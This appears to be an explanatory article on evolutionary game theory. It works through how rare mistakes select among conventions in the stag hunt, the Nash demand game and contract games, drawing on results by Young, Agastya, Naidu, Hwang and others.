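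Adding a third action to the stag hunt can change which convention wins. Suppose a hunter can also walk through the forest beating a drum, which always gives the drummer a payoff of −1, so hunters drum only by mistake. The noise drives deer towards a partner hunting stag, who then gets 18, and scares off every hare, so a partner hunting hare gets nothing. If a share p of a hunter's sample under the hare convention shows drumming, hunting stag is worth 18p and hunting hare 2(1 − p), so stag is a best reply once p reaches a tenth. With s = 30, three instances of drumming can end the hare convention, while ending the stag convention still takes ten mistaken choices of hare, so stag hunting now wins.

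The result depends on the assumption of uniform mistakes, under which hunters are as likely to drum by accident as to make a mistake that lowers their payoff far less. This assumption also means that anyone applying the model has to decide which mistakes people could make, including some that would hardly ever appear in a record of their actions. Leaving out an action because nobody uses it can change the prediction.

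### Selection and welfare

The stag hunt and the effort game show that adaptation with rare mistakes need not lead to the convention that is best for everyone. The resulting loss in payoff has no upper limit. Suppose two stag hunters get 100 each instead of 4, and a hare hunter whose partner hunts stag gets 99 instead of 3. A player who deviates alone still loses 1 under the stag convention and 2 under the hare convention. All the best replies are the same as before, so with s = 30 it still takes ten mistakes to leave the stag convention and twenty to leave the hare convention. The population ends up mostly hunting hare for a payoff of 2 each, although everyone would get 100 under the stag convention.

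This happens because players compare only their own payoffs from each action, given what the others do. A hunter who chooses stag also benefits the other hunter, but that benefit doesn't affect the choice, so it doesn't affect how many mistakes it takes to change it.

Larger groups make the problem worse. In Mailath's team game, let high effort be worth V instead of 8 when the whole team makes it, while low effort is still worth 3. High effort has the larger range of states leading to it only if it is already the better choice when half the population makes it. In a team of n workers, this requires

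V > 3 × 2ⁿ⁻¹.

| Team size | High effort must be worth more than |
|---|---|
| 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 12 |
| 5 | 48 |
| 10 | 1,536 |

Every extra member doubles the payoff needed, because a single idle worker is enough to ruin the whole team's output.

Mailath and colleagues also found that the process does select the equilibrium everyone prefers if the two actions have the same security level, meaning the same worst possible payoff. In the stag hunt, however, the worst payoff is 0 for stag but 2 for hare, and the risk of getting nothing makes the stag convention fragile.

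Efficient conventions fare better in pure coordination games, because a player who fails to coordinate gets nothing under any convention. Young proved that in these games the process never selects a convention if another would give every role more. But it can still select a convention that is worse than another for one role and no better for the other. Young gives an example with four conventions, whose payoffs are (23, 13), (23, 12), (40, 1) and (1, 20). The first two are both stochastically stable, even though the first gives the column player more and the row player the same.

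The reason is again a detour. Row players get 23 under either convention, so both are equally easy to leave for the one that gives them 40. From there, the route that needs the fewest mistakes goes through (1, 20), where row players get 1 and are equally willing to switch to either of the conventions that give them 23. The column player's extra 1 has no effect, because column players' decisions determine the number of mistakes needed only for the step from (40, 1) to (1, 20), which is the same for both trees.

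The process does not maximise the total payoff either. In the example of the client and the builder, the long-run outcome is contract A, which gives the two sides a total of 12, whereas B would give them 14 and C would give them 21.

Changing the payoff from failed coordination can alone change the long-run convention. Suppose the hunters' villages promise 1.5 from a common store to anyone who hunts stag while the other hunter goes after a hare. Hunting stag is then worth 4p + 1.5(1 − p), which is at least 2 + p once p reaches a third. With s = 30, leaving the stag convention now takes twenty mistakes, while leaving the hare convention takes only ten. Stag hunting becomes the long-run outcome, and the villages seldom have to draw on the store because hunters who follow this convention rarely come home with nothing.

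## Why does haggling over a pie lead to the Nash bargaining solution?

In the marriage example, a couple gets nothing unless their proposals match exactly. Bargaining often doesn't require an exact match. A landlord who asks for 40 per cent of the harvest can reach a deal with a tenant who asks for 50, although their demands leave a tenth of the harvest unclaimed.

John Nash modelled this kind of haggling in 1953 with what economists now call the Nash demand game. Two players each demand a share of a pie at the same time. If the demands add up to no more than the whole pie, both players get what they asked for and anything left over is wasted. Otherwise, neither player gets anything.

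When the tenant is sure to demand 60 per cent, the landlord's best reply is to demand exactly 40. Asking for more would give both nothing, and asking for less would leave part of the harvest unclaimed. The same reasoning applies to any other demand, so every exact division of the pie is a strict equilibrium. If players must demand whole tenths, and at least one tenth, there are nine such divisions, from 90–10 to 10–90, and any of them can become a convention.

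Nash had already proposed a way to choose among them in 1950. Let u(x) be the landlord's utility from a share x, and v(1 − x) the tenant's utility from the rest, both measured so that failing to agree is worth zero. The Nash bargaining solution is the division that maximises the product

u(x) × v(1 − x).

If utility is proportional to a player's share, the product is x(1 − x), which is largest when each side gets half.

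The players in adaptive play don't know about the Nash product, or even each other's utilities. Yet Young proved in *An evolutionary model of bargaining* (1993) that if both sides sample equally many past deals and mistakes are rare, they will spend nearly all their time at or very near the division that maximises the product.

### How a division comes undone

Suppose landlords and tenants have settled on 50–50, each samples a hundred past deals (s = 100), and utility is proportional to the share. Some tenants then demand 60 per cent by mistake. A landlord who finds such demands in a share p of the sample can keep asking for 50, which succeeds with probability 1 − p, or ask for 40, which is safe either way. Asking for 40 is a best reply once

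0.4 ≥ 0.5(1 − p), or p ≥ 1/5.

So the shift to 40–60 takes twenty mistakes. Once enough landlords have conceded, tenants who see this will ask for 60 on purpose, and the population can complete the shift without further mistakes.

At 70–30, a landlord who gives way by one step loses a seventh of the current share, so landlords give way after 15 mistakes by tenants. Tenants would lose a third of theirs, so they give way only after 34 mistakes by landlords. In general, if δ is the size of a step, a player with a share x gives way once mistakes make up a fraction δ/x of the sample. The side with the larger share therefore gives way after fewer mistakes. The table gives the number of mistakes for each division in which landlords get at least half, and the other four divisions are mirror images.

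| Landlord–tenant | Tenants' mistakes that make landlords give way | Landlords' mistakes that make tenants give way | Resistance to leaving | Product of shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0.25 |
| 60–40 | 17 | 25 | 17 | 0.24 |
| 70–30 | 15 | 34 | 15 | 0.21 |
| 80–20 | 13 | 50 | 13 | 0.16 |
| 90–10 | 12 | – | 12 | 0.09 |

No other way of leaving these divisions takes fewer mistakes. At 50–50, for example, if tenants mistakenly demanded 70, landlords would drop to 30 only after seeing forty such demands in a sample of a hundred. If tenants mistakenly asked for only 40, landlords would raise their demand to 60 only after seeing 84.

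The easiest way out of every other division leads one step closer to 50–50, so these exits form a tree rooted at 50–50, with a total resistance of 114. Any tree rooted at another division must include an exit from 50–50, which takes twenty mistakes, and its total is at least 117. An equal split is therefore the long-run outcome.

### From counting mistakes to Nash's product

Sawa (2021), in *A prospect theory Nash bargaining solution and its stochastic stability*, derives these counts for other utility functions. A landlord with a share x compares a certain u(x − δ) with a chance 1 − p of getting u(x), and gives way once

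p ≥ 1 − u(x − δ)/u(x).

Multiplying this fraction by the landlords' sample size, s₁, gives the number of mistakes. For a small step δ, it is approximately

s₁ × δ × u′(x)/u(x),

where u′(x) is the rate at which the landlord's utility rises with the share. The corresponding number for tenants, who sample s₂ deals, is s₂ × δ × v′(1 − x)/v(1 − x).

Assume that neither side likes risk, so each extra slice of pie adds no more utility than the one before. As the landlords' share x grows, landlords become easier to move and tenants harder to move. The resistance to leaving a division is the smaller of the two numbers. It is largest where the falling number meets the rising one, which is where

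s₁ × u′(x)/u(x) = s₂ × v′(1 − x)/v(1 − x).

This is also the condition for the maximum of

u(x)^s₁ × v(1 − x)^s₂,

as one can check by taking the logarithm and setting its derivative to zero. If the two sides have equal samples, this division is the Nash bargaining solution. If they don't, it is a weighted version in which each side's utility has its sample size as an exponent.

Suppose landlords get utility √x from a share x of the pie, while tenants' utility is still proportional to their share. Landlords are then risk-averse, and would rather have a quarter of the pie for certain than a one-third chance of all of it. With equal samples, the condition becomes 1/(2x) = 1/(1 − x), so landlords get a third. At a 50–50 split, eleven high demands from tenants in a sample of a hundred would be enough to make landlords settle for 40 percent, whereas a risk-neutral landlord would need twenty.

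If each side's utility is proportional to its share, but landlords sample 200 deals and tenants 100, landlords get two thirds. On a grid of tenths, the closest division is 70–30. It takes 29 mistakes to make landlords leave 70–30 and 34 to make tenants leave, while only 25 are needed to leave 60–40.

These results require samples that are large compared with the number of steps. If players can demand any whole percentage but sample only twenty deals, a single mistake can move any division between 20–80 and 80–20 one step in either direction. These divisions then all tie, so the model hardly narrows down the outcome. In Sawa's numerical example, which also uses steps of one per cent, players sample 10,000 past demands.

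### Who matters within each side?

If people on the same side differ, the least informed and most risk-averse members determine what their whole side can expect in the long run. Suppose the convention is 50–50, and most landlords sample a hundred deals but some sample only thirty. It takes twenty mistakes by tenants to make the better-informed landlords lower their demands, but only six to move the less informed ones. If the less informed landlords happen to be the ones who bargain in the following rounds, their lower demands fill the record. In his survey, Young stresses the role of the smallest sample, and a laboratory experiment by Edoardo Gallo found a difference in the direction the theory predicts.

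As the mistake rate approaches zero, even one such person in a large population is enough, because the probability of drawing the same person repeatedly doesn't depend on the mistake rate. But a tenant has reason to ask for 60 only after seeing 84 landlords in a sample of 100 ask for 40. If only one landlord in a thousand gives way easily, such a sample is extremely unlikely. At realistic mistake rates, the ordinary landlords would probably matter more.

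Differences between the sides stop mattering if people sometimes switch roles, as when someone who buys a house later sells one. Anyone who gives way easily as a buyer may also appear as a seller, so neither side gives way more easily than the other, and the long-run outcome is a 50–50 split. This holds even if people differ in how much they know and how much they dislike risk, as long as the same kinds of people can appear on both sides.

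The size of a group can also affect its share. *Evolutionary Bargaining with Intentional Idiosyncratic Play* (Naidu, Hwang and Bowles, 2009) presents a model in which each player sees what everyone on the other side did last, so a player's sample is as large as the other group. If there are 100 landlords and 200 tenants, it takes twice as many mistakes to persuade a landlord that a given fraction of tenants has changed its demands as it takes to persuade a tenant that the same fraction of landlords has. If utility is proportional to share, the landlords get two thirds of the pie.

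Naidu and colleagues also ask what happens if people deviate only in ways that would benefit them if others followed. In the demand game, this doesn't change the long-run division when steps are small, because the easiest way out of a division already begins with people who ask for too much and who gain when the other side gives way. In games where proposals must match exactly, it does matter whether mistakes are restricted in this way, and uniform mistakes lead instead to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

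### When asking for less costs little

So far, any unclaimed part of the pie has gone to waste. *Perseverance, Information and Stochastically Stable Outcomes* (Agastya 1994) lets players recover some of it. If the demands add up to no more than the whole pie, each player gets the share demanded plus a fixed fraction of what is left. Agastya calls this fraction perseverance, because it measures how much a player can secure beyond an initial minimum. Surprisingly, the more persevering side does worse in the long run.

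Suppose landlords recover half of any unclaimed surplus and tenants recover none. At 50–50, a landlord who asks for 40 out of caution gets 40 if the tenant has demanded 60, but 45 if the tenant has demanded only 50. Caution now costs the landlord 5 instead of 10 when it turns out to have been unnecessary. If a share p of the sample consists of high demands, asking for 40 is a best reply once

0.40p + 0.45(1 − p) ≥ 0.50(1 − p), or p ≥ 1/9.

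That is twelve mistakes instead of twenty in a sample of a hundred. A landlord who recovered the entire surplus would lose nothing by asking for less, and a single high demand would be enough.

Agastya shows that each side's exponent is now its sample size times the fraction of the surplus it does not recover. With equal samples and proportional utility, the landlords in this example have half the tenants' weight, so they get a third of the pie. Because landlords recover more of the surplus, they are willing to ask for less, and tenants learn to take advantage of this. Agastya's proof allows only small mistakes, in which a player's demand is one step away from a best reply.

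An outside option can also weaken a player, but for a different reason. In Sawa's version of the game, each player can take an outside option instead of bargaining, and judges what bargaining yields against the value of that option. Players feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. A player who turned down a sure tenth of the pie to bargain will experience getting nothing as a loss, and may give way early to avoid it.

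But a very good outside option makes people hold out, because they feel a small concession more keenly when their share is close to what the option is worth. Sawa combines these effects using standard experimental estimates of how people value gains and losses. Against an opponent with no outside option, a player whose option is worth anything up to 49.9 per cent of the pie gets less than half. For example, a player whose option is worth a tenth of the pie gets about 42 per cent.

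### When only a few divisions are possible

The derivation assumes that players can make small concessions, which may not be possible if they are dividing a few houses or paintings. Bilancini, Boncinelli and Vicario (2024), in *Memory retrieval in the demand game with a few possible splits*, study the case where the only choices are an equal split and two unequal ones that mirror each other. The outcome is still 50–50 when the samples are equal, but Nash's weighted product can give the wrong answer when they are unequal.

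Suppose landlords sample 200 deals and tenants 100, and the possible divisions are 75–25, 50–50 and 25–75. Counting the mistakes needed to move between conventions gives a different result from the weighted product, which favours 75–25 because 0.75² × 0.25 is about 0.14, while 0.5² × 0.5 is 0.125.

- The cheapest tree rooted at 50–50 takes 68 mistakes. It takes 34 to go from 75–25 to 25–75, and another 34 to go from there to 50–50.
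- The cheapest tree rooted at 75–25 takes 84 mistakes. It takes 34 to go from 25–75 to 50–50, and another 50 to go from there to 75–25.

This happens because tenants who get only 25 have little to lose. If 34 of the landlords in a tenant's sample have asked for 25 by mistake, the tenant may as well ask for 75. Mistakes of asking for too little rarely matter on a fine grid, but here they overturn the convention that the weighted product favours.

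If the unequal divisions are 60–40 and 40–60 instead, the better-informed landlords do get their 60 per cent. With these sample sizes and proportional utility, the unequal convention wins only if the smaller share is above about 29 per cent. So making the unequal splits less extreme can turn an equal long-run outcome into an unequal one. Bilancini and colleagues found a similar pattern when they started with a fine grid of divisions and gradually removed those closest to 50–50. The better-informed side's share rose at first, then the outcome jumped to an equal split.

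### More than two players

With three or more players, some may be able to work together without the rest. *An Evolutionary Bargaining Model* (Agastya 1994) studies workers who each demand a wage and whose output depends on who works together. An allocation is in the core if it divides everything the full group can produce and no smaller group could produce more on its own than its members receive. If adding a worker to a larger team raises output by at least as much as adding the same worker to a smaller one, the conventions are exactly the core allocations.

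Suppose three workers can produce 12 together, the first two can produce 10 without the third, and no other group can produce anything. In the core, the first two get at least 10 between them, so the third gets at most 2. If all three sample equally many rounds, have utility proportional to their wages and make only small mistakes, the long-run wages are close to 5, 5 and 2. These wages maximise the product of the three utilities within the core. Outside the core, the product is largest at 4 each, but the first two workers would then do better on their own.

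### What does this add to Nash's axioms?

Nash's original argument for his solution involved neither learning nor mistakes. He set out four conditions, or axioms, that a reasonable solution should meet:

- the players waste nothing;
- players in identical positions get the same utility;
- multiplying one player's utility by a positive constant does not change the division;
- removing options that the players would not have chosen does not change it either.

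Nash proved that only his solution has all four properties, and in Young's model they follow from how people behave. Conventions waste nothing because a player who expects part of the pie to go unclaimed will ask for it. Sides with the same utilities and sample sizes are equally easy to shift to a new demand. Multiplying a player's utility by a constant has no effect because the number of mistakes needed to shift a convention depends on utility only through the ratio u(x − δ)/u(x). On a fine grid, removing a distant division changes nothing because the easiest shift is to a neighbouring division.

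Others had already derived Nash's solution from individual behaviour. The lecture notes *Behavioural Economics* describe the demand game as the beginning of the "Nash program", which tries to connect such axioms with games in which everyone acts alone. They also point out that Ariel Rubinstein's bargaining model, in which players take turns making offers, leads to the same division when the delay between offers is very short. Ken Binmore and Hans Carlsson each obtained it from versions of the demand game with added uncertainty. But as Agastya notes, they assumed that the players were already in equilibrium, whereas adaptive play explains how players reach equilibrium without knowing each other's utilities. *Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice* calls this line of work the "Evolutionary Nash Program".

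Without the requirement that identical players get the same, the other axioms allow each player's utility to have any positive exponent. Economists usually interpret these exponents as bargaining power. The axioms don't determine how large they are, but in Young's model they are the sample sizes.

But the result depends on how people adapt. Dawid and Dermietzel (2004), in *How Robust is the Equal Split Norm?*, simulated a hundred people who imitate successful strategies instead of choosing best replies to past demands. When every strategy was a fixed demand, nearly everyone soon asked for half. But when some people could recognise an opponent's strategy and adjust to it, the population repeatedly moved far from equal division.

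Such responsive players do as well as those who always ask for half when they meet each other, so their number can drift upwards. Once they exceed half the population, someone who always demands the whole pie does better than average, because every responsive opponent gives in. Dawid and Dermietzel note that the Nash division mostly disappears in models where people first make investments that enlarge the pie but that they cannot write into a contract.

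### Is information really bargaining power?

A large sample of past deals helps the players in Young's model because a few unusual demands make up a smaller part of it. Ten high demands are 10 per cent of a sample of 100 and 5 per cent of a sample of 200. However many deals the players see, they never learn how badly the other side needs a deal, which would be valuable information in everyday bargaining.

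Anything else that made players slower to react would have the same effect. Suppose landlords sampled only 100 deals but did not give way until they had seen twice as many high demands as would make giving way their best reply. They would get two thirds of the pie, just as if they had sampled 200. So the exponent measures how hard it is to change a side's expectations, and having more information is only one reason it might be hard.

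A landlord can't gain this kind of power alone, either. One who studies 200 deals while the others study 100 may predict tenants' demands a little better, but the convention is as easy to dislodge as before. The landlords' long-run share rises only if the landlords who give way most easily become less willing to do so.

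## Why do contract norms favour balanced terms?

In the demand game, two sides can reach a deal even if their demands leave part of the pie unclaimed, but in Young's contract game, both get nothing unless they name exactly the same terms. The client and the builder were playing a contract game, as were the couples deciding who would own their property.

Young is describing the standard terms that people need before they can do business. Someone selling a house takes the usual contract and fills in the blanks rather than negotiating over every possible form. If buyer and seller expect different forms, no higher rule determines which to use, because that rule would itself have to be a convention.

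### The least satisfied side

Here, a side's satisfaction with a contract means its payoff as a share of its payoff under its favourite contract. The figures for the client and the builder are as follows.

| Contract | Payoffs (client, builder) | Client's satisfaction | Builder's satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 6 | 30% | 60% |
| B | 4, 10 | 20% | 100% |
| C | 20, 1 | 100% | 10% |

Young proved in 1996 that the long-run contract is efficient, meaning that no other contract would give every side more, and that it comes close to maximising the satisfaction of the least satisfied side. Contract A does best by this measure, at 30 per cent, and it was also the long-run outcome. In *Conventional Contracts* (1998), Young called such terms egalitarian because their payoffs lie near the middle of the efficient range.

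As in the marriage example, this result arises without anyone aiming at it, because the least satisfied side switches most easily. A side whose satisfaction is w will switch to its favourite contract once that contract makes up a fraction w/(1 + w) of its sample. That fraction is 9 per cent if w is 0.1, and a third if w is 0.5.

Young notes a resemblance to John Rawls's principle that institutions should do as well as possible by the worst off. But Young measures each side's satisfaction against its own best outcome, not against the other side's payoff. Under contract A, the client and the builder both get 6, yet the client counts as less satisfied because the client could have had 20.

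### The exchange of arrows

The proof compares whole trees because the contract that is hardest to leave is not always selected. Let S be the selected contract, and let K be the contract that maximises the satisfaction of its least satisfied side. Let F be the favourite contract of the side that is least satisfied under S. Let w(S), w(K) and w(F) be the satisfaction of the least satisfied side under each contract.

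Take the tree with the lowest total resistance rooted at S. Remove the arrows that leave K and F, and add one arrow from S to F and another from F to K. The result is a tree rooted at K. As shares of a sample, the four arrows have these resistances:

- the removed arrow out of K had at least w(K)/(1 + w(K));
- the removed arrow out of F had at least w(F)/(1 + w(F));
- the new arrow from S to F has at most w(S)/(1 + w(S)), because the least satisfied side gets its favourite;
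- the new arrow from F to K has at most w(F)/(w(F) + w(K)).

Since the process selected S, the new tree cannot have a lower total than the old one. Therefore

w(S)/(1 + w(S)) ≥ w(K)/(1 + w(K)) − e, where e = w(F)/(w(F) + w(K)) − w(F)/(1 + w(F)).

(Young deals separately with the case where F and K are the same contract. If more than two groups have to agree, the same argument works with each satisfaction level raised to the power 1/(n − 1), where n is the number of groups.)

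The error term e is small if F leaves the other side with almost nothing, or if K nearly satisfies everyone. Suppose landlords and tenants can agree on any division of the harvest in equal steps, and each side's utility is proportional to its share. The inequality then implies that the worse-off side gets at least the following share.

| Size of a step | Guaranteed share of the harvest |
|---|---|
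| 10% | 36.8% |
| 1% | 47.9% |
| 0.1% | 49.8% |

With only a few contracts, the theorem may guarantee nothing. If contract C is worth 30 to clients instead of 20, A still has the highest minimum satisfaction, at 20 per cent, but the process selects B, under which clients' satisfaction is 13 per cent. Young observes that such departures seem to arise only when one group gains a lot and the others lose relatively little. Here, moving from A to B raises the builders' payoff from 6 to 10 and lowers the clients' from 6 to 4. Young also constructs examples with four contracts in which the error is as large as the theorem allows, so the bound cannot be improved in general.

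A similar exchange proves that the selected contract, S, is efficient. Suppose some contract G gave every side more than S. Redirecting to G all the arrows that point to S, and giving S the arrow that left G, turns the tree rooted at S into one rooted at G. (If G pointed directly to S, that arrow is reversed.) Every change lowers the resistance, because people leave S more readily than they leave G, and move to G more readily than to S. So the tree rooted at S could not have had the lowest total resistance.

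### The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution

When the steps are very small, each side's favourite contract leaves the other with almost nothing, and the error vanishes. The long-run contract then gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get, and that fraction is as large as possible. This is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed in 1975 as an alternative to Nash's.

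The two solutions agree on 50–50 when both sides' utilities are proportional to their shares. They differ for the risk-averse landlords whose utility from a share x is √x. Those landlords got a third of the harvest in the demand game, but they get about 38 per cent in the contract game, where the condition is √x = 1 − x.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution also lacks one of the properties that Nash required, because removing a contract that nobody would have settled on can change the outcome. Suppose utilities are again proportional to shares, and a law forbids any lease that gives the landlord more than 60 per cent. The demand game stays at 50–50. In the contract game, the landlords' best possible share is now 60 per cent, so an equal split gives them a larger fraction of their best outcome than before, and tenants can no longer tempt them with anything better than 60. With very small steps,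 landlords end up with 37.5 per cent and tenants with 62.5, so that each side gets the same fraction of its best possible share. Landlords therefore lose an eighth of the harvest, even though their share was already below the legal limit.

### Why the two games differ

In both games, the conventions are the same efficient divisions. The games differ only in what happens when the demands add up to less than the whole, and this affects which mistakes can easily upset a convention. Suppose the convention is 50–50, landlords sample a hundred deals, and some tenants mistakenly ask for a different share. The table gives the number of such mistakes that would make a landlord adjust.

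| Tenants ask for | Landlord changes to | Mistakes needed in the demand game | Mistakes needed in the contract game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 80 | 84 |
| 60% | 40% | 20 | 56 |
| 40% | 60% | 84 | 46 |
| 10% | 90% | 56 | 36 |

In the demand game, asking for 40 per cent is the safe choice for a landlord, so the main threat to the convention is tenants who ask for slightly more. In the contract game, a landlord who asks for 40 per cent gets nothing from tenants who still expect 50–50. Landlords have much more reason to switch when the new terms are better for them, and the most reason when the offer is most generous.

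Ken Binmore, Larry Samuelson and Young analysed such games in *Equilibrium Selection in Bargaining Models* (2003). They found simple conditions that are enough to identify the long-run outcome, though the conditions vary with the learning process. According to Naidu and colleagues, the 2003 paper also obtained the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution for the contract game and the Nash solution for the demand game. Young had conjectured in 1996 that many such models would select fairly central terms, even though small changes in the rules alter the exact terms.

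### Deviating on purpose

In the contract game, the easiest way to leave the 50–50 convention begins with tenants accidentally offering to hand over nine tenths of the harvest. Naidu and colleagues find this implausible as an account of economic conflict, because workers who strike and employers who lock them out are trying to get better terms. In their model, players therefore deviate from a best reply intentionally, and only towards terms they would prefer.

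This can reverse the outcome, as an example with three contracts shows. The last two columns give the lowest total resistance of any tree rooted at each contract, as a share of a sample. The calculations follow Naidu and colleagues' 2009 draft.

| Payoffs | Product | Satisfaction | Uniform mistakes | Intentional deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 60 | 300 | 14%, 100% | 0.266 | **1.456** |
| 12, 20 | 240 | 33%, 33% | **0.170** | 1.500 |
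| 36, 1 | 36 | 100%, 2% | 0.372 | 1.689 |

Uniform mistakes select the contract with equal satisfaction. Intentional deviations select the one with the largest product, which is the Nash solution.

Contract norms favour balanced terms because a shift towards one side has to push the other into accepting less. If tenants get y and landlords demand terms that would leave tenants with y − d, tenants accept once those demands make up a fraction y/(2y − d) of their sample. For a small step d, this is slightly more than half, and the excess is proportional to d/y, the fraction of their payoff that tenants would give up. The same holds for landlords. The hardest division to leave is the one where a small step against either side would take the same fraction of that side's payoff, which is also where Nash's product is largest.

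Very large samples are needed to tell these fractions apart because they are all so close to one half. If landlords and tenants can agree on any whole percentage and each samples a hundred deals, every division from 25–75 to 75–25 ties. With uniform mistakes and the same sample size, only 49–51, 50–50 and 51–49 remain.

The Nash result for contracts also requires the two groups to be equal in size. In Naidu and colleagues' model the smaller group gets better terms, as it did in the demand game, but the effect can be much larger. Suppose the harvest is divided in tenths between 100 landlords and 200 tenants. From 50–50, it takes 56 landlords to shift the division by a tenth in their favour, but 112 tenants to shift it by a tenth in theirs. The same imbalance holds at every other division, so the long-run contract is 90–10 in the landlords' favour. With 110 tenants it is 70–30. In the demand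 game, 200 tenants would still have kept a third of the harvest.

### When costly deviations are rarer

Under logit choice, the probability of a deviation falls exponentially with the payoff that the person deviating loses. Sung-Ha Hwang, Wooyoung Lim, Philip Neary and Jonathan Newton applied this rule to the contract game in *Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice* (2018), both with and without intentional deviations. Their results and the earlier ones together give four bargaining solutions.

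The table includes the landlords' share of the harvest in an example in which a landlord's utility from a share x is 2√x, a tenant's utility equals the tenant's share, the two groups are the same size, and the steps are very small.

| | Any deviation possible | Intentional deviations only |
|---|---|---|
| **Uniform** | Kalai–Smorodinsky: 38% | Nash: 33% |
| **Logit** | Logit bargaining solution: 25% | Egalitarian: 17% |

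The egalitarian solution gives both sides the same payoff, here about 0.83 each. With small steps, about half of either side must deviate to push the other into a concession, so the number of deviations hardly affects which contract is most secure. Security depends mainly on how much each deviator loses, which is roughly their payoff under the current contract. People with low payoffs therefore deviate most readily, and a contract is most secure when the poorer side gets as much as possible.

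This kind of equality depends on how much people have at stake. If landlords' utility were √x instead of 2√x, they would still get 38 and 33 per cent under uniform mistakes, but under logit choice their share would rise from 25 or 17 per cent to 38 per cent. Doubling landlords' stakes makes them less willing to risk losing a deal to get better terms.

The Logit bargaining solution was new, and oddly, it can leave one side worse off when the harvest becomes worth more to that side. Suppose both sides' utilities are proportional to their shares, and the whole harvest is worth 1 to each. Each side then gets 0.5. If the harvest becomes worth 1.1 to landlords, their long-run payoff falls to 0.47, because when the best possible offer is worth more to landlords, it is easier to tempt them away from terms that suit them.

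Hwang, Lim, Neary and Newton ran an experiment with 100 students in Hong Kong to see how people deviate from best replies. In each of five sessions, two groups of ten played 200 rounds of a contract game with five possible contracts. Students saw how many people on the other side had chosen each contract in the previous round, but not what those people would earn. More than 90 per cent of choices were best replies. Of the 1,012 deviations, 844 (83 per cent) were towards terms at least as good for the student as the best reply. Students also deviated more often when their best reply had a low payoff.

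The 83 per cent figure overstates how deliberate the deviations were. For a student doing badly under the current terms, more of the other contracts are better, so even random deviations would often look intentional. Students still aimed higher clearly more often than chance would predict in four of the six situations with enough data. In one role, students whose best reply was the middle contract aimed higher in 94 per cent of their deviations, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. In the other role, the figure was 41 per cent, which is no evidence of intention.

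Hwang, Lim, Neary and Newton conclude that the egalitarian solution is the most likely long-run norm of the four. They infer this from the deviations, because 200 rounds are too few to observe the long run. Three of the sessions settled on the Nash contract, and only one on the egalitarian contract. In three pilot sessions where students could see both sides' payoffs, everyone quickly settled on equal payoffs, but they may have already held that norm before the experiment.

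### Can unequal terms win?

All four solutions assume groups of equal size. Hwang, Naidu and Bowles (2017) drop this assumption in *Social Conflict and the Evolution of Unequal Conventions* and find that a convention that is both unequal and wasteful can be the long-run outcome.

Suppose rich and poor people can follow an equal contract that gives each person 3, or an unequal one that gives a poor person 1 and a rich person 4. The equal contract's payoffs have the larger sum and the larger product. There are 100 rich people, and everyone sees what everyone on the other side does. The table shows how many deviations it takes to overturn each contract, and who has to make them.

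| | To end the unequal contract | To end the equal contract |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform mistakes, 100 poor | 25 rich | 43 poor |
| Intentional deviations, 100 poor | 58 poor | 75 rich |
| Intentional deviations, 200 poor | 115 poor | 75 rich |

In the last row, the unequal contract wins, as it does with these payoffs whenever there are more than 131 poor people. Nobody organises in this model, so people deviate together only by chance. A large share of a small group is more likely to do this than the same share of a large group, just as ten coin tosses are more likely than a hundred to come up at least 70 per cent heads.

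Deviations can be partly intentional. Hwang and colleagues let people deviate against their own group's interest with probability ε^ι, where ι measures how intentional deviations are. At ι = 1, mistakes are uniform. In this example with 200 poor people, the unequal contract wins if ι is above 3. At ε = 0.1, this means a rich person proposes the equal contract by mistake less than once in a thousand times.

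Networks can have the same effect as numbers. Suppose each rich person deals with two villages of five poor people, and each village deals with two rich people. Under the unequal contract, six of the ten villagers a rich person deals with must refuse it before that person accepts the equal one. Under the equal contract, only two rich people need to deviate to convert a village to the unequal one, and each further deviation can then convert the next village. Hwang and colleagues prove that the unequal contract wins in such networks if the villages are large enough and deviations are intentional enough. They also find that, as in the demand game, a class gains from seeing more of what the other class does.

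The disadvantage of being a large class can disappear if its members act together. Belloc and Bowles (2013), in *The Persistence of Inferior Cultural-Institutional Conventions*, point out that if all the workers in a firm either conform or deviate together, the number of firms matters rather than the number of workers. In the example, if the 200 poor people acted in groups of ten, only twelve groups would be needed to end the unequal contract. Young had considered shocks that move many people at once, such as the news that Rosa Parks had refused to give up her bus seat. He argued that such shocks leave the selected contract unchanged as long as each affects a small fraction of the population and every class is equally likely to be affected. The second condition does not hold if only one class is organised.

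Hwang and colleagues compare their model with the decline of serfdom in England, which disappeared between about 1350 and 1450 although no law repealed it. At Holywell-cum-Needingworth, recorded refusals to perform labour services rose from 21 between 1288 and 1339 to 191 between 1353 and 1403. In the American South, white citizens desegregated lunch counters in over 100 cities within a year of the first sit-in, several years before the Civil Rights Act of 1964. In both cases the people who stood to gain started the change, which fits the assumption of intentional deviations much better than that of uniform mistakes.

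These cases are weaker evidence that smaller groups have an advantage. The Black Death greatly reduced the number of peasants, which in the model makes it easier for them to overturn an unequal convention. But it also made labour scarce, so landlords had more to lose by insisting on the old terms. Both changes favoured the peasants, and the history of serfdom alone is not enough to separate their effects.

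## Does the answer depend on how people make mistakes?

In the contract game, the long-run terms changed when people deviated on purpose, or when deviations with large payoff losses became rarer. Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, showed that if the mistake rate can differ from one state to another, suitable rates can make any strict convention the long-run outcome.

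### How to save the stag

The village of ten hunters who all observe one another abandons the stag if at least four of them experiment in the same year, and abandons the hare if at least seven do.

Now suppose people experiment less when they are eating well. Under the hare convention each hunter still experiments with probability ε, but under the stag convention only with probability ε². Leaving the stag convention then has a probability of order (ε²)⁴ = ε⁸, and leaving the hare convention one of order ε⁷. The stag convention is now harder to leave, so rare mistakes select it. The table gives the share of years in which the village hunts stag.

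| Mistake rate under hare | Same rate under stag | One tenth of the rate under stag | Square of the rate under stag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.07% | 82% | 82% |
| 0.01 | under 0.001% | 0.6% | 98% |
| 0.001 | under 0.001% | under 0.001% | 99.8% |

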